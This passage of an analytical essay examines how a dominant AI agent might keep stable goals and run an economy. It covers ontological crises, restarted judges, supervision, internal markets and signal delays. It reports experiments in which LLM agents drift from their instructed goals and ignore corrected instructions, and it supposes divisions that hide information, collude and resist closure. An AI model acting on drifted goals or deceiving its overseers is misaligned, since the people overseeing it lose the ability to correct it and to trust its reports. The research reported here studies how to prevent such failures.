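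The obstacle therefore rules out a particular kind of certainty, but it doesn't rule out stable goals in general. Engineers routinely replace software without proving that the new version is sound. A dominant agent, with no rival to hurry it, could test each successor for centuries before giving it any power. But tests provide evidence only about the situations they cover, so the agent would still have to decide how much risk to accept at each upgrade.

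### Goals that a better theory leaves behind

A successor could be perfectly loyal and still not know what its goal means. An agent defines its goal in terms of how it thinks the world works, and it may later find a better theory that lacks those terms. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is an account of what exists. In the paper's example, an agent that knows only classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and can no longer use its goal to judge how good any given state is.

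The same could happen to a goal that people care about more. Suppose a religious community builds an agent to protect souls, and the agent's best theory of the mind doesn't include souls. It could protect whatever comes closest to a soul, such as conscious experience or memory, or it could conclude that nothing is left to protect. These choices would lead to very different futures, and nothing in the original file would determine which is right.

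de Blanc's method looks for the best translation between the old theory and the new one. In his test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five positions. A computer search matches positions in the two models so that each model predicts the other's movements and observations as closely as possible. The best of ten runs matched the two right-hand ends almost exactly, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end.

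The case is easy because the agent can see when it is at the end of the corridor. If it had wanted to stand in the third of the original four positions, de Blanc's figures would give full value to the fourth of the five new positions and about half to the middle one. That is a reasonable compromise, but nothing in the original goal required it. The search also gave different answers from different starting points, so two faithful copies of the agent could end up with different goals.

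de Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a limited number of states and would take too much computation for large ones. An agent could avoid the problem by defining its goal purely in terms of what its sensors report, since these reports mean the same under any theory. The utility functions in Everitt and colleagues' theorem work in much this way, because they depend only on the history of actions and observations. But de Blanc objects that sensor readings are only a proxy for the changes we want in the world, and an agent could manipulate them.

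### Restarted judges, votes and resets

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* allows for the possibility that an AI system's goals will change. Finnveden and colleagues think designers might be able to keep a system's goals cleanly separate from everything it learns. But humans seem to store their values across many habits and intuitions, and if AI systems do the same, new experience may sometimes shift their values. Finnveden and colleagues therefore describe how an institution could keep its values even if those of its members occasionally drifted.

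**Restarting an unchanged judge.** The stored mind that the institution consults on hard cases can also catch drift, because each fresh copy starts with the original values. If the forest managers have come to think of neat rows of pine as wilderness, a judge without their ten thousand years of experience should notice. But it would repeat any mistake in the original design. It also hears only the cases that someone sends it, and managers who no longer see pine rows as a problem will not think to ask about them. The institution could reduce this risk by also sending it randomly chosen cases.

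**Briefing several copies differently.** The judge has to learn about ten thousand years of events, and what it hears first may affect its verdict. The institution can start several copies of the judge, present the events to them in different orders and let some of them advise on how to brief the others. The copies then discuss the case together. If their verdicts differ, the institution knows that the briefing affected them. But comparing verdicts doesn't reveal a bias that all the briefings share, which would be likely if the managers wrote every surviving record of the forests.

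A majority vote among many systems with slightly different backgrounds removes random drift, just as it removes random errors in stored data, but it doesn't remove errors that the systems share. It can even make those errors more likely. If a misleading case gives each of 11 systems a 60% chance of error, the majority is wrong about 75% of the time.

**Resetting workers.** Workers whose tasks need little background can return to a well-tested state at regular intervals, perhaps every day. This stops small changes from building up over years. It doesn't prevent changes between resets, and a reset worker that meets the same misleading experience may drift in the same way again. The worker also loses anything useful it learned, unless the institution finds a way to pass that on without the drift.

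**Supervision by less-exposed systems.** Some work needs years of accumulated knowledge, so the institution cannot keep resetting the systems that do it. Other systems with less exposure can supervise and retest them instead. Finnveden and colleagues accept that these supervisors may misjudge some actions, but expect them to prevent catastrophic ones, especially if they can read the supervised systems' thoughts. A supervisor would probably stop a plan to burn down the forest, but might well approve each of a thousand small changes that together turned it into a plantation.

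### What it costs to rule out drift

These checks find disagreements, such as when a well-informed system supports something its less-informed versions strongly oppose. A disagreement can be a sign of drift, or a sign that one system has learned something. Suppose an experienced manager wants to let a forest burn, and the restarted judge is horrified. The manager may have stopped caring about the forest, or it may have learned that the trees need fire to release their seeds. The institution can explain the ecology to the judge and see whether it changes its mind. But if the disagreement is about whether souls exist, there may be no neutral facts to offer.

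Finnveden and colleagues expect that the institution could usually find the cause of a disagreement and change the AI's design to fix it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes one way such repairs could fail. A system that rewrites itself to perform better may also increase the range of patterns it can represent. If that range grows without limit, a finite number of corrections may no longer teach it a general rule. It could learn not to plant pines in the forests where someone had corrected it, but keep planting them everywhere else.

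When nobody can resolve a disagreement, a cautious institution can keep its systems away from whatever caused the disagreement and settle for an acceptable but imperfect decision. In the extreme case, it bans all reasoning that might cause its values to drift, which halts progress in philosophy. It could also halt technological and social change, so that no situation arises that its original values do not cover. If it did this too early, it might never leave Earth and would be destroyed with the planet.

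Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution with all these options could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. This seems reasonable for an institution that would give up philosophy if necessary, but much less convincing for one that wants to keep its values and also find out whether they are right.

Keeping the same goals may get easier with time. Once an agent reaches technological maturity, meaning it has invented essentially all the important technologies, physics and engineering should surprise it less often. Ontological crises would therefore be a danger mostly early on, while its theories were still changing. That would help an agent that wanted to last a billion years, but it might have to get through its riskiest upgrades before its methods for checking them were mature.

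### Do lasting things keep their values?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks all this underestimates how readily values change. His 2022 review of MacAskill's book, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, argues that living forever is far from enough to keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't die either, but its values often change and it "consistently rots". People change their values within a single lifetime. Hanson also sees many good reasons to doubt that advanced AI will keep its values in a separate module that learning cannot change.

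His examples show that an agent that never dies can still change, but they are weaker evidence about an agent that is trying not to change. Firms change as their staff turn over every few decades, their founders leave, and competitors push them to adapt. No firm can bring back its founder as she was at the start and let her overrule the board. Software mostly changes because programmers rewrite it, or because the machines and programs around it change. An old program running on an exact simulation of its original computer still behaves as it did originally.

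The remedies above also do not depend on values being stored in a separate module. A restarted judge is a copy of a whole mind, so it has the original values even if they are spread through all its habits of thought. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that values might stabilise by default if immortality were combined with technological maturity, reliable alignment that takes few resources, and AI systems that are equally effective whatever their goals.

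Hanson's comparison with firms is more convincing for the institution around the judge. Someone has to decide which cases the judge hears, who writes its briefings and when its decision is final. The rules for these decisions could change gradually, as a company's procedures do, until the judge had no influence even though it was perfectly preserved. The institution could also ask the judge to review the rules, but it would have to keep doing so. Gradual change in the rules seems a more serious threat than the lack of a value module, because each change might look like a sensible improvement at the time.

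### Experiments on goal drift

Researchers have begun to measure drift in AI agents built from language models. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They gave each model a goal, such as maximizing profit or limiting the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The model then received news stories and emails that pushed it toward the opposite goal without ordering it to switch. The researchers compared its investments with those the same model made without this pressure. If the share of its budget invested in stocks that fit its goal was 80% without the pressure and 60% with it, its drift score would be 0.2.

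Over 30 rounds, models simply given profit as their goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93, while scores for the emissions goal were between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling the models to pursue only the stated goal and ignore everything else reduced drift significantly in every case. With the simple profit instruction, the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o drifted more than their smaller counterparts.

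A harder test asked models to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some of which included more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of profit-seeking, though it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones. Even 240 runs without a wrong purchase are weak evidence about long periods. If the true chance of drift were 1.2% per run, the chance of seeing no drift in 240 runs would still be about one in twenty, and an agent with that rate would almost certainly drift at least once within 1,000 runs.

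The main cause seemed to be imitation of past behaviour. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with equally long filler text, the models drifted much less. When the researchers replaced the models' own earlier responses with nonsense, drift increased with the amount of nonsense. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, so the researchers treat it as only suggestive.

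In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from minor fluctuations, these models did not drift over 30 rounds of pressure. The researchers then had each model take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had run badly for 30 rounds, and gave it the full record. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting in the same direction. Some other models seemed to recognise the correct goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal in their instructions.

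Restarting judges may therefore not prevent drift. The new models had no history of drift and had the correct goal in their instructions, yet several still picked up the drift from the record of another agent's work. A judge would have to read such records to understand its cases. The effect depends on the setting, however. When the researchers moved the test to a simulated emergency room, where the models had to put insured patients first, most models recovered fully and only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift.

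In another test by Menon and colleagues, a model pursued profit for 15 rounds before the researchers rewrote its original instructions to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 still consistently pursued profit. So correcting the stored goal does not always correct the behaviour, because the model may follow its own past actions instead.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can lose its goal. In commitment drift, the goal drops out of the text the model is working from. In binding drift, the goal is still there, but the model loses track of what it refers to. An accurate archive is a good remedy for commitment drift because the agent can reread the goal. It helps the forest manager less, because that agent still has the word "wilderness" but has attached it to the wrong forests.

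Drift can be sudden. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models manage a simulated vending-machine business, in runs that can exceed 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model fell into a "meltdown" loop in some runs and rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly linked to the model's memory filling up. Regular resets would probably help, but measuring average performance would give little warning of such failures.

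None of these agents was trying to preserve its values, and none could restart an earlier version of itself or check a decision with other copies. Their goals came from a few lines of instructions, and the conflicts were simple choices between two options. The results show that a system can have its goal correctly recorded and still act against it, but not how often this would happen to a far more capable agent that was watching for it. The improvement between 2025 and 2026 is encouraging for anyone who wants stable goals, but it came on a test that was too easy in places even for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

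### How training changes a model's values

Training changes the model itself, so it more closely resembles an agent's continued learning. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four small models through the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They repeatedly asked the models 550 questions about 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed.

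Most of the change came early, when the models learned to imitate example conversations. Training one model on real chatbot conversations raised its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, and that probability neared its peak after only 9% of this training. Training the same model on a different set of examples hardly made it more neutral, but moved it 15 points toward supporting immigration.

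The next stage, which trains models to prefer some answers over others, usually changed their values less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the standard datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers express nearly the same values. Still, one method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points. When the researchers created answers that differed clearly in values, this stage could also reshape a model's values.

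Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested whether further training can undo such changes. They used survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly gave different answers, and varied the share of training examples that reflected each group's view. The models usually ended up more one-sided than their training data. The researchers then took 11 versions of one model, whose answers ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic, and tried to bring each back to an even balance.

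More imitation training on a roughly balanced set of examples returned every version to balance. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, left the versions close to where they had started unless most of the examples favoured the opposite side. Some versions that went through a form of reinforcement learning did not return to balance with any mixture of examples. How hard a value is to change therefore depends on the training method as well as the data.

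Consistent training also made preferences harder to change. One intervention on the finished model changed 58% of its answers when both stages of training had been neutral, but only 2% when both had favoured Republican answers. An agent that wanted to keep its values fixed could similarly reinforce them at every stage. But multiple-choice survey answers are very different from the goals of an agent that plans for the future, and the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest systems.

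Models that train themselves can change in ways nobody chose. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) measured the safety of several models before and after they trained on data they had generated, and every one became less safe. One agent avoided phishing websites before training itself but lost this caution completely afterwards. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) likewise argues that agents can lose their alignment after release as they adapt to experience. A careful agent would compare each new version with the old one before using it, so these results mainly show what happens without this check.

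Liu and colleagues also found that values can pass from one model to another without appearing in the training data. They trained small models on a larger model's answers to ordinary tasks, which included no explicit questions of opinion, and the small models picked up the larger model's political preferences. A dominant agent could therefore pass on its values to its successors just by training them on its everyday work. If those values had already drifted, the successors would inherit the drift, and a search of the training data for objectionable opinions might not find it.

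## Allocating resources by central plan or by market

An agent whose goals never changed could still waste most of its resources. It would have to keep deciding which mines supply which factories, how to divide electricity between computers and smelters, and which projects to drop. Soviet planners handled similar decisions badly for just one country.

How well a dominant agent has to run its economy depends on whether anyone else can grow. Suppose it holds 99% of all resources and grows by 2% a year, while an independent group holds 1% and grows by 3%. The group would catch up in about 470 years, but the agent could stop it long before then. If nobody is independent, an agent that grows slowly gets less of what it wants, but its position isn't threatened. It then only has to run the economy well enough to keep its power stations, repair shops and weapons working, a much lower standard than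 a company faces in a competitive market.

### The socialist calculation debate

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) traces the debate over central planning to Ludwig von Mises, who argued in 1920 that a socialist planner could not allocate resources efficiently. His argument was about capital goods, such as machines and steel, which people use to make other things. If the state owns all capital goods, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. A planner who could build a bridge from either steel or concrete then has no common unit for comparing what each choice takes away from other projects.

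Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that planners could imitate a market. A planning board would announce a price for every good and tell factory managers to treat it as fixed. If they ordered more steel than the mills produced, the board would raise the price, and if steel piled up, the board would lower it. After enough of these adjustments, supply would match demand, even though the state still owned the factories and mills.

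In 1945 Friedrich Hayek shifted the argument from prices to knowledge. Much of the knowledge that matters in an economy is local, soon out of date or hard to put into words. A shipping agent may know that a particular vessel will sail half empty next week, but by the time a central planner learns this, the ship has left. In a market the shipping agent can offer cheap freight at once, and other people can respond to the lower price without knowing about the ship.

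The debate mixed the problem of gathering facts with the problem of computing a plan from them, and better computers affect the two differently. A planner with every relevant fact might still need centuries to work out what to do. Unlimited computing power would remove that delay, but the planner still couldn't use facts it never received.

### How hard a plan is to compute

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich treated planning as what is now called linear programming. The planner chooses how much of each good to make to maximize total value with the resources available. Each unit of a good takes the same inputs, however many are made. Suppose a computer takes 2 units of energy and 1 of steel, a probe takes 1 of energy and 2 of steel, and the agent values each at 3. With 90 units each of energy and steel, the best plan is to make 30 computers and 30 probes, worth 180 in total.

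Solving the problem also gives a shadow price for each resource, which is the extra value that one more unit of it would allow. One more unit of energy would raise the total here to 181, so energy has a shadow price of 1, and so does steel. If a factory could make an antenna worth 1.5 from one unit of each, whoever runs it can tell from these prices that the inputs are worth 2 elsewhere, without knowing anything about probes. This partly answers Mises, since energy and steel now have a common unit of value although nobody has traded them.

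A central plan becomes much harder to compute as the number of goods grows. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (Shalizi, 2012) shows that for *n* goods and *m* constraints, with a permitted error of ε, the method with the best guarantee needs a number of steps proportional to (*m* + *n*)^(3/2) × *n*² × log(1/ε). If the constraints grow in proportion to the goods, the number of steps grows like *n*^3.5, so a thousand times as many goods takes about 30 billion times as much work.

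By one count, the Soviet economy had 12 million distinct products in 1983. Good software on a 2012 desktop computer could solve a problem with that many variables in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed it would take one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan must treat the same product in two cities as two goods. With only a thousand locations, there are 12 billion variables, and computing a single plan takes about 30 billion seconds, or a thousand years. The table extends his example to faster machines and to a million locations.

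| Computer speed, relative to Shalizi's assumption | Time for one plan, 1,000 locations | Time for one plan, 1,000,000 locations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 years | 30 trillion years |
| 1,000 | 1 year | 30 billion years |
| 1 million | 9 hours | 30 million years |
| 1 billion | 30 seconds | 30,000 years |
| 10¹⁵ | far less than a second | 12 days |

More computing power will eventually make it possible to plan an economy of any fixed size, but it does not change how quickly the work grows with the size of the economy. If the number of goods and the speed of the planner's computers both rise tenfold, each plan takes about 316 times as long. A tenfold increase in speed alone lets the planner handle less than twice as many goods in the same time. With this method, the work depends only on the logarithm of the allowed error, so accepting an error of 10% instead of 0.01% still leaves a quarter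 of the work.

Lange's proposal doesn't avoid the problem because, as far as we know, the best prices are as hard to compute as the best plan. Shalizi cites a result by Rob Axtell that trade between pairs of agents can come close to balanced prices in a time that grows only like *n*². A thousand times as many goods would take a million times as much work, rather than 30 billion times. But the outcome depends on the order of the trades and has other properties that nobody controls well.

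Fixed costs make the planner's problem harder. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk uses much the same fuel and crew whether it carries one crate or a hundred, so the planner can't schedule a tenth of a flight for a tenth of the cost. No general method solves large problems of this kind efficiently. Markets have trouble with them too, because fixed costs tend to produce monopolies, and the theorems that show markets are efficient no longer apply.

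The thousand-year figure is close to a worst case. The formula covers any linear program, but most real goods need only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so faster methods may work. Shalizi considered splitting the economy into parts and planning each separately, but found that all the parts compete for the same labour. In an economy of machines, they would compete for electricity. A planner could ignore the weaker connections between parts and accept some shortages and surpluses. Each part would then look much like a firm, and Shalizi compares the mismatches between them to "the anarchy of the market".

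He concluded that an optimal plan for a whole economy would be out of reach for the foreseeable future. That matters less to a dominant agent than it did to socialists who hoped to outperform capitalism. The agent can start from last year's plan, change the parts that worked worst and leave the rest. Its economy would produce less than it could, which is a loss if the agent wants as much as possible of something. But I see no reason in the mathematics why the economy would collapse.

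### Knowing what the plan is for

A planner also needs to know how many towels are worth giving up for one more nappy, and the same for every other pair of goods in every place. Shalizi thought a dictator would be no better at this than anyone else, because one person cannot have real preferences about millions of trade-offs. The dictator has to leave most of them to officials, who decide them by their own values. A company avoids the problem because it can compare everything by profit.

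An agent with a simple goal is in a similar position to the company. If it only wants to build telescopes, steel is valuable only insofar as it helps build them, and shadow prices can measure that value. An agent that wants people to live as they choose has a harder task because it must find out what they choose, and people often discover that they dislike what they asked for. Shalizi argues that sales give producers feedback on this, and that nobody has proposed a substitute as rich and easy to use that isn't really a market. Such an agent would probably leave consumer markets in place, even if it planned heavy industry in full detail.

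### Gathering local knowledge

A central plan needs accurate data, but people lie to planners about what they have and what they can produce, and Shalizi sees no good mathematical way of dealing with that. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI could weaken Hayek's case against central planning by turning local knowledge into something a headquarters can collect, copy and use.

Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. Each of them makes an effort that no contract can specify in advance, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Afterwards they bargain over the proceeds, and each receives a share that reflects how much they add to every group they could work in. A manager who owns the ovens has something to fall back on if bargaining fails, so she has more reason to make the effort.

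If her knowledge can't leave her head, the ovens are useless to headquarters without her. Central ownership then weakens her incentives and gains nothing in return, so the managers should own the ovens. This is Hayek's conclusion in the language of modern economics. Once AI can record what she knows, headquarters can own both the ovens and the knowledge. Central ownership is then certain to be more productive if

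λ > 1 + 3α,

where λ is the factor by which joint direction raises the return on a manager's effort, and α is the share of the return from working with headquarters that she could earn alone. If α is 0.2, central ownership wins whenever coordination raises the return by more than 60%. It may also win with less, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Headquarters must be able to process what it collects as well. With *N* managers and a headquarters that can handle only *K* of them at once, the condition becomes

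λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

For a chain of 100 cafés with α still at 0.2, coordination needs to multiply returns about twelvefold if headquarters can handle ten cafés. If headquarters can handle all 100, coordination needs to raise returns by just over 20%.

Some retail chains have already moved toward central planning. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which biscuits to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store would stock. These cases show that a headquarters can take over decisions that once needed someone on the spot. They are weaker evidence about a whole economy, because both companies still bought flour, trucks and electricity at market prices.

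Much of the model doesn't apply to an agent that staffs its branches with copies of itself, because a copy with the same goals as headquarters has a reason to work hard even if it doesn't own the oven. Only the questions about information remain, and on those Hayek's side still has good arguments.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb questions which way knowledge will move. He points out that a franchise's headquarters often holds the knowledge that is hardest to write down, such as how to market a product or run a supply chain. AI could bring these skills to a single restaurant owner, who would then need headquarters less. He also expects AI to spread quickly to many people, and doubts that a model of firms supports conclusions about socialism. A dominant agent could limit who gets AI, in which case his point about its spread would not apply. His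 point about skills would still apply, because a branch that knew everything headquarters knew could manage on its own.

A more serious difficulty is that the economy grows more complicated as the planner becomes more capable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that machines create new contingencies, so smarter planners may face a harder problem. Billions of machines that invent products and change their methods every hour would produce local knowledge much faster than the shopkeepers Hayek had in mind. Sending all of it to the centre could use more resources than the knowledge was worth, even with perfect sensors.

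Some useful knowledge also doesn't exist until somebody tries something. No sensor can measure how well a new alloy would work in a factory that has never used it. In a market, an inventor whom nine investors have turned down can go to a tenth. A single planner can run any number of experiments, but it has to choose them all, so it may never fund an idea that its own way of thinking rejects. I think this is the best surviving form of Hayek's argument. It gives a reason to expect slower progress under a dominant agent, but not a loss of control.

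### Markets inside a computer

An agent that owns everything can still use prices. *Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) contains the best-developed proposal for doing this with machines, which is to run large computer systems as markets. Miller and Drexler called these agoric systems, after the Greek word for a marketplace. Programs of any size, from a simple routine to a large database, buy and sell processor time, storage space, communication channels and each other's services. The owner of a machine charges the programs that run on it, each program passes its costs on to those it serves, and the final user pays the total.

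A companion paper, *Incentive Engineering* (Drexler and Miller, 1988), describes how a processor could auction each slice of its time. The highest bidder runs and pays the second-highest bid. If three programs bid 9, 6 and 4, the first one runs and pays 6. A program's bid decides whether it wins but not what it pays, so it can do no better than bid what the time is worth to it. A program waiting for the processor isn't running, so it can't raise its bid. The auction therefore lets bids rise automatically. For example, a bid that starts at 2 and rises by 3 every second reaches 14 after four seconds. Under normal conditions, every program that can pay eventually gets its turn.

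Each program pays rent for the storage it uses and covers that rent by charging fees to the programs that rely on it. When nobody is willing to pay for a program, it loses its space, so the system clears out unused data without a central cleaner. Prices also determine whether a program stores a result or recalculates it. If a calculation costs 2 units and other programs request the result ten times an hour, storing it saves 20 units an hour. The program keeps the result while the hourly rent is below 20 units and deletes it if a memory shortage raises the rent to 25.

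Miller and Drexler expected a market to work better than central scheduling in large systems because a scheduler applies one general rule to everything. A common rule gives every program an equal turn, so a program can get more than its share by splitting itself into many. The scheduler also lacks information about which tasks are urgent. Thousands of programmers have that information and can build it into their programs' bids. Miller has kept his broader view that central planning has shortcomings, and in an interview posted decades later by Agoric, a company that develops smart contracts, he discussed why AI has not changed them.

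Miller and Drexler didn't want markets everywhere, because bargaining and bookkeeping take computing time, and for small tasks this overhead exceeds the savings. They expected "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". The same reasoning is the usual explanation of why firms exist, since giving an employee an instruction is cheaper than negotiating a contract for every task.

Some computer systems do allocate resources by market. *Spawn* (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992) sold idle time on a network of workstations. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2025) describes an auction in which users inside Google bid for long-term quotas of computing resources. It simulates a clock auction, in which the price of any scarce resource rises until demand no longer exceeds supply. But markets have not replaced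 ordinary scheduling inside most computers. One likely reason is that programs under one owner usually cooperate anyway, so a market adds overhead without solving a problem.

### Keeping control of the ends

Miller and Drexler note that in a system with a single owner, money just circulates and serves to provide information. A dominant agent could use an internal market for this purpose. Prices would determine how things get done, while the agent alone would choose the goals. Whether this arrangement would last depends on what happens to the parts of the system that trade.

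Suppose the agent has a spare data centre that either its mining division or its telescope division could use for a month. This would advance the agent's goals by 8 units if mining used it and by 5 if the telescopes did. Each division knows its own figure, but headquarters knows neither. If the agent rewards each division for its own output and asks how much its project is worth, both will claim 10.

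A second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, gives each division a reason to bid what the resource is worth to it. If mining values the resource at 8 and bids 8, while the telescope division bids 5, mining wins, pays 5 and records a profit of 3. If mining exaggerated and bid 12 in a month when the telescope division bid 9, it would pay 9 for something worth 8. When each division's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, the auction produces an average value of 6.7 a month, compared with 5 for choosing the winner at random.

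The agent still controls which goals are pursued, because it decides how much credit a tonne of ore or a new star map earns. If its need for ore halves, it halves the credit for each tonne. The data centre is then worth 4 to the mining division, and the telescope division wins the next auction without a further order.

The market can misallocate resources when the divisions keep what they earn. After a year of such profits, the mining division has 36 units in reserve. The telescope division then finds a use worth 9 but has only 4 units left, so mining outbids it and puts the resource to a use worth only 6. Shalizi makes the same point about human markets, which respond to people's needs only as far as they can pay.

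The divisions could also collude. If the telescope division agrees to bid nothing in return for part of the savings, the data centre still goes to the right division, but the price falls to zero. Headquarters then concludes that it has computers to spare and doesn't build the new ones it needs.

Monopoly is harder to avoid, because building two of something is often wasteful. If one division runs the only plant for a certain chip, each chip costs 2 to make, and three customers value a chip at 10, 7 and 4, the division makes the most profit by charging 7 and selling two. The third customer goes without, even though they value the chip at twice what it costs to make.

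In each of these cases a division has gained by making the agent worse off. A division that cares about its profits would also have reason to hide information, resist closure and press for rules that favour it. Whether it does so depends on what its managers want. If they share the agent's goals and treat profit only as a calculation, mining will give up the data centre whenever the telescopes need it more. But if the agent trains its managers on profit, or makes more copies of the profitable ones, it may end up with managers who want profit for its own sake, much as competition between independent agents might produce them. Divisions that share the agent's goals can just report 8 and 5, so an internal market with real rewards is most useful when divisions don't share those goals, which is also when it is most dangerous.

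As remedies, the agent can cancel unspent credits at the end of each month, order monopolies to sell at cost and replace managers often. Miller and Drexler also observe that a computer system can prevent rule-breaking, while human law can usually only punish it. A mining division with no connection to the weapons can't buy control of them at any price. But such constraints block only the routes that the designers thought of, and they don't stop a division from sending headquarters misleading reports. A careful agent would therefore use markets for things like electricity, storage and spare parts, and keep direct command of its weapons, its archive of original values and the training of new minds. Google's auction already works this way, since a team that wins more computing power gains no say in the company's purpose.

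### Copies that want the same thing

Human firms also face agency costs, which are the losses that arise when people who are supposed to act for someone else act for themselves, plus the cost of monitoring them. Wei Dai argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that AI could remove much of this burden. Fixed costs and network effects already favour large companies in many industries, but the cost of coordinating human employees rises faster than their number and eventually stops a company from growing. Copies of one AGI could profitably run much larger parts of the economy, and they would not need an explicit utility function as long as they all tried to do what the same person wanted.

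Small losses at each layer of a hierarchy compound. Suppose every manager directs ten subordinates, and each layer loses 5% of the value headquarters intended, through self-interest or misunderstanding. An organisation of ten million workers has about seven layers and keeps 70% of the value, while one with a trillion workers has twelve layers and keeps 54%. If using copies of one agent reduced the loss to 0.1% per layer, the larger organisation would keep almost 99%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why an agent made of loyal copies might grow far larger than a human company could while remaining manageable.

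Market economies also involve a lot of planning, because most people work inside organisations and follow instructions there. Shalizi quotes Herbert Simon's image of a Martian whose telescope shows firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. The Martian would see mostly green in both the United States and the Soviet Union. A dominant agent would extend this planning to the whole economy. It would lose the market prices that help firms plan, so it would have to replace them by calculating shadow prices or running an internal market.

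Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would be as rigid, unimaginative and meddlesome as a large human bureaucracy. He accepts that extra layers of administration would heavily burden some singletons, and that whether the benefits of coordination outweighed the burden would depend on their structure and technology. Dai's argument gives a reason to expect a light burden for an agent made of copies, provided that the copies don't each care mainly about themselves and don't diverge as they learn.

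Loyal copies can still share a mistake, just as sites that run the same repair program can, and there is no rival firm whose better method would reveal it. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it, so that failures stay local and better ideas can develop. A dominant agent could similarly use different methods in different regions. This would reduce efficiency, and the regions would need enough independence for a comparison of their results to be informative.

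Copies of an agent can have the same goals but different information. Two copies that both want to protect as much forest as possible may each ask for the only firefighting aircraft, because each sees only the fire in its own region. To settle this, they only have to tell each other what they see and compare the fires, and they need no auction or reward to keep their reports honest. This is easy within one planet but much harder when messages take years to arrive.

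## Holding distant parts together

If a dominant agent spreads through the galaxy, its copies around different stars have to wait years for a reply to a message, because nothing travels faster than light. Until the reply comes, they must either do nothing or decide alone, so the agent can't run its territory the way a government runs a country.

### How long signals take

A signal crosses a computer chip in about a third of a billionth of a second, less time than the chip takes to do one step of its work. AI 2027, a scenario of AI development, describes distant campuses that work almost as if they were next door, because messages between them take only a few milliseconds. Light takes about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth.

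The same delay matters more to a mind that thinks faster. The table gives one-way light-speed delays and how long they would seem to minds that think a thousand or a million times as fast as a human.

| Distance | Delay | At 1,000 times human speed | At 1 million times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across a data centre (300 metres) | 1 millionth of a second | 1 thousandth of a second | 1 second |
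| Halfway round the Earth | 0.07 seconds | 1 minute | 19 hours |
| Earth to Mars at its farthest | 22 minutes | 15 days | 42 years |
| Nearest star | 4.2 years | 4,200 years | 4.2 million years |
| Across the galaxy | 100,000 years | 100 million years | 100 billion years |

A colony could slow its thinking or switch itself off while it waited for an answer. But then it couldn't respond to a failing reactor or a local rebellion, so some part of it would have to keep running with the authority to act.

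### Size against unity

Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, worked out what such delays mean for very large computers. He compared the time a signal takes to cross a system with the time the system takes over one step:

S = length / (signal speed × time per step)

A human brain is about 0.1 metres long, its signals travel at around 100 metres per second, and its neurons take about a thousandth of a second per step, so S is about 1. S was between 0.001 and 0.01 for a microprocessor of the time, and about 3 for the Internet. The higher S is, the more steps each part takes before signals from the rest reach it. If the parts of a galaxy-wide agent took a full second per step, S would be about 3 trillion.

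A human mind acts as a whole within a few tenths of a second. From this, Sandberg calculated that a human-like mind running at normal speed could extend at most 30,000 kilometres without being slowed by signal delays. By the same reasoning, a mind that ran a million times faster would have to fit within 30 metres.

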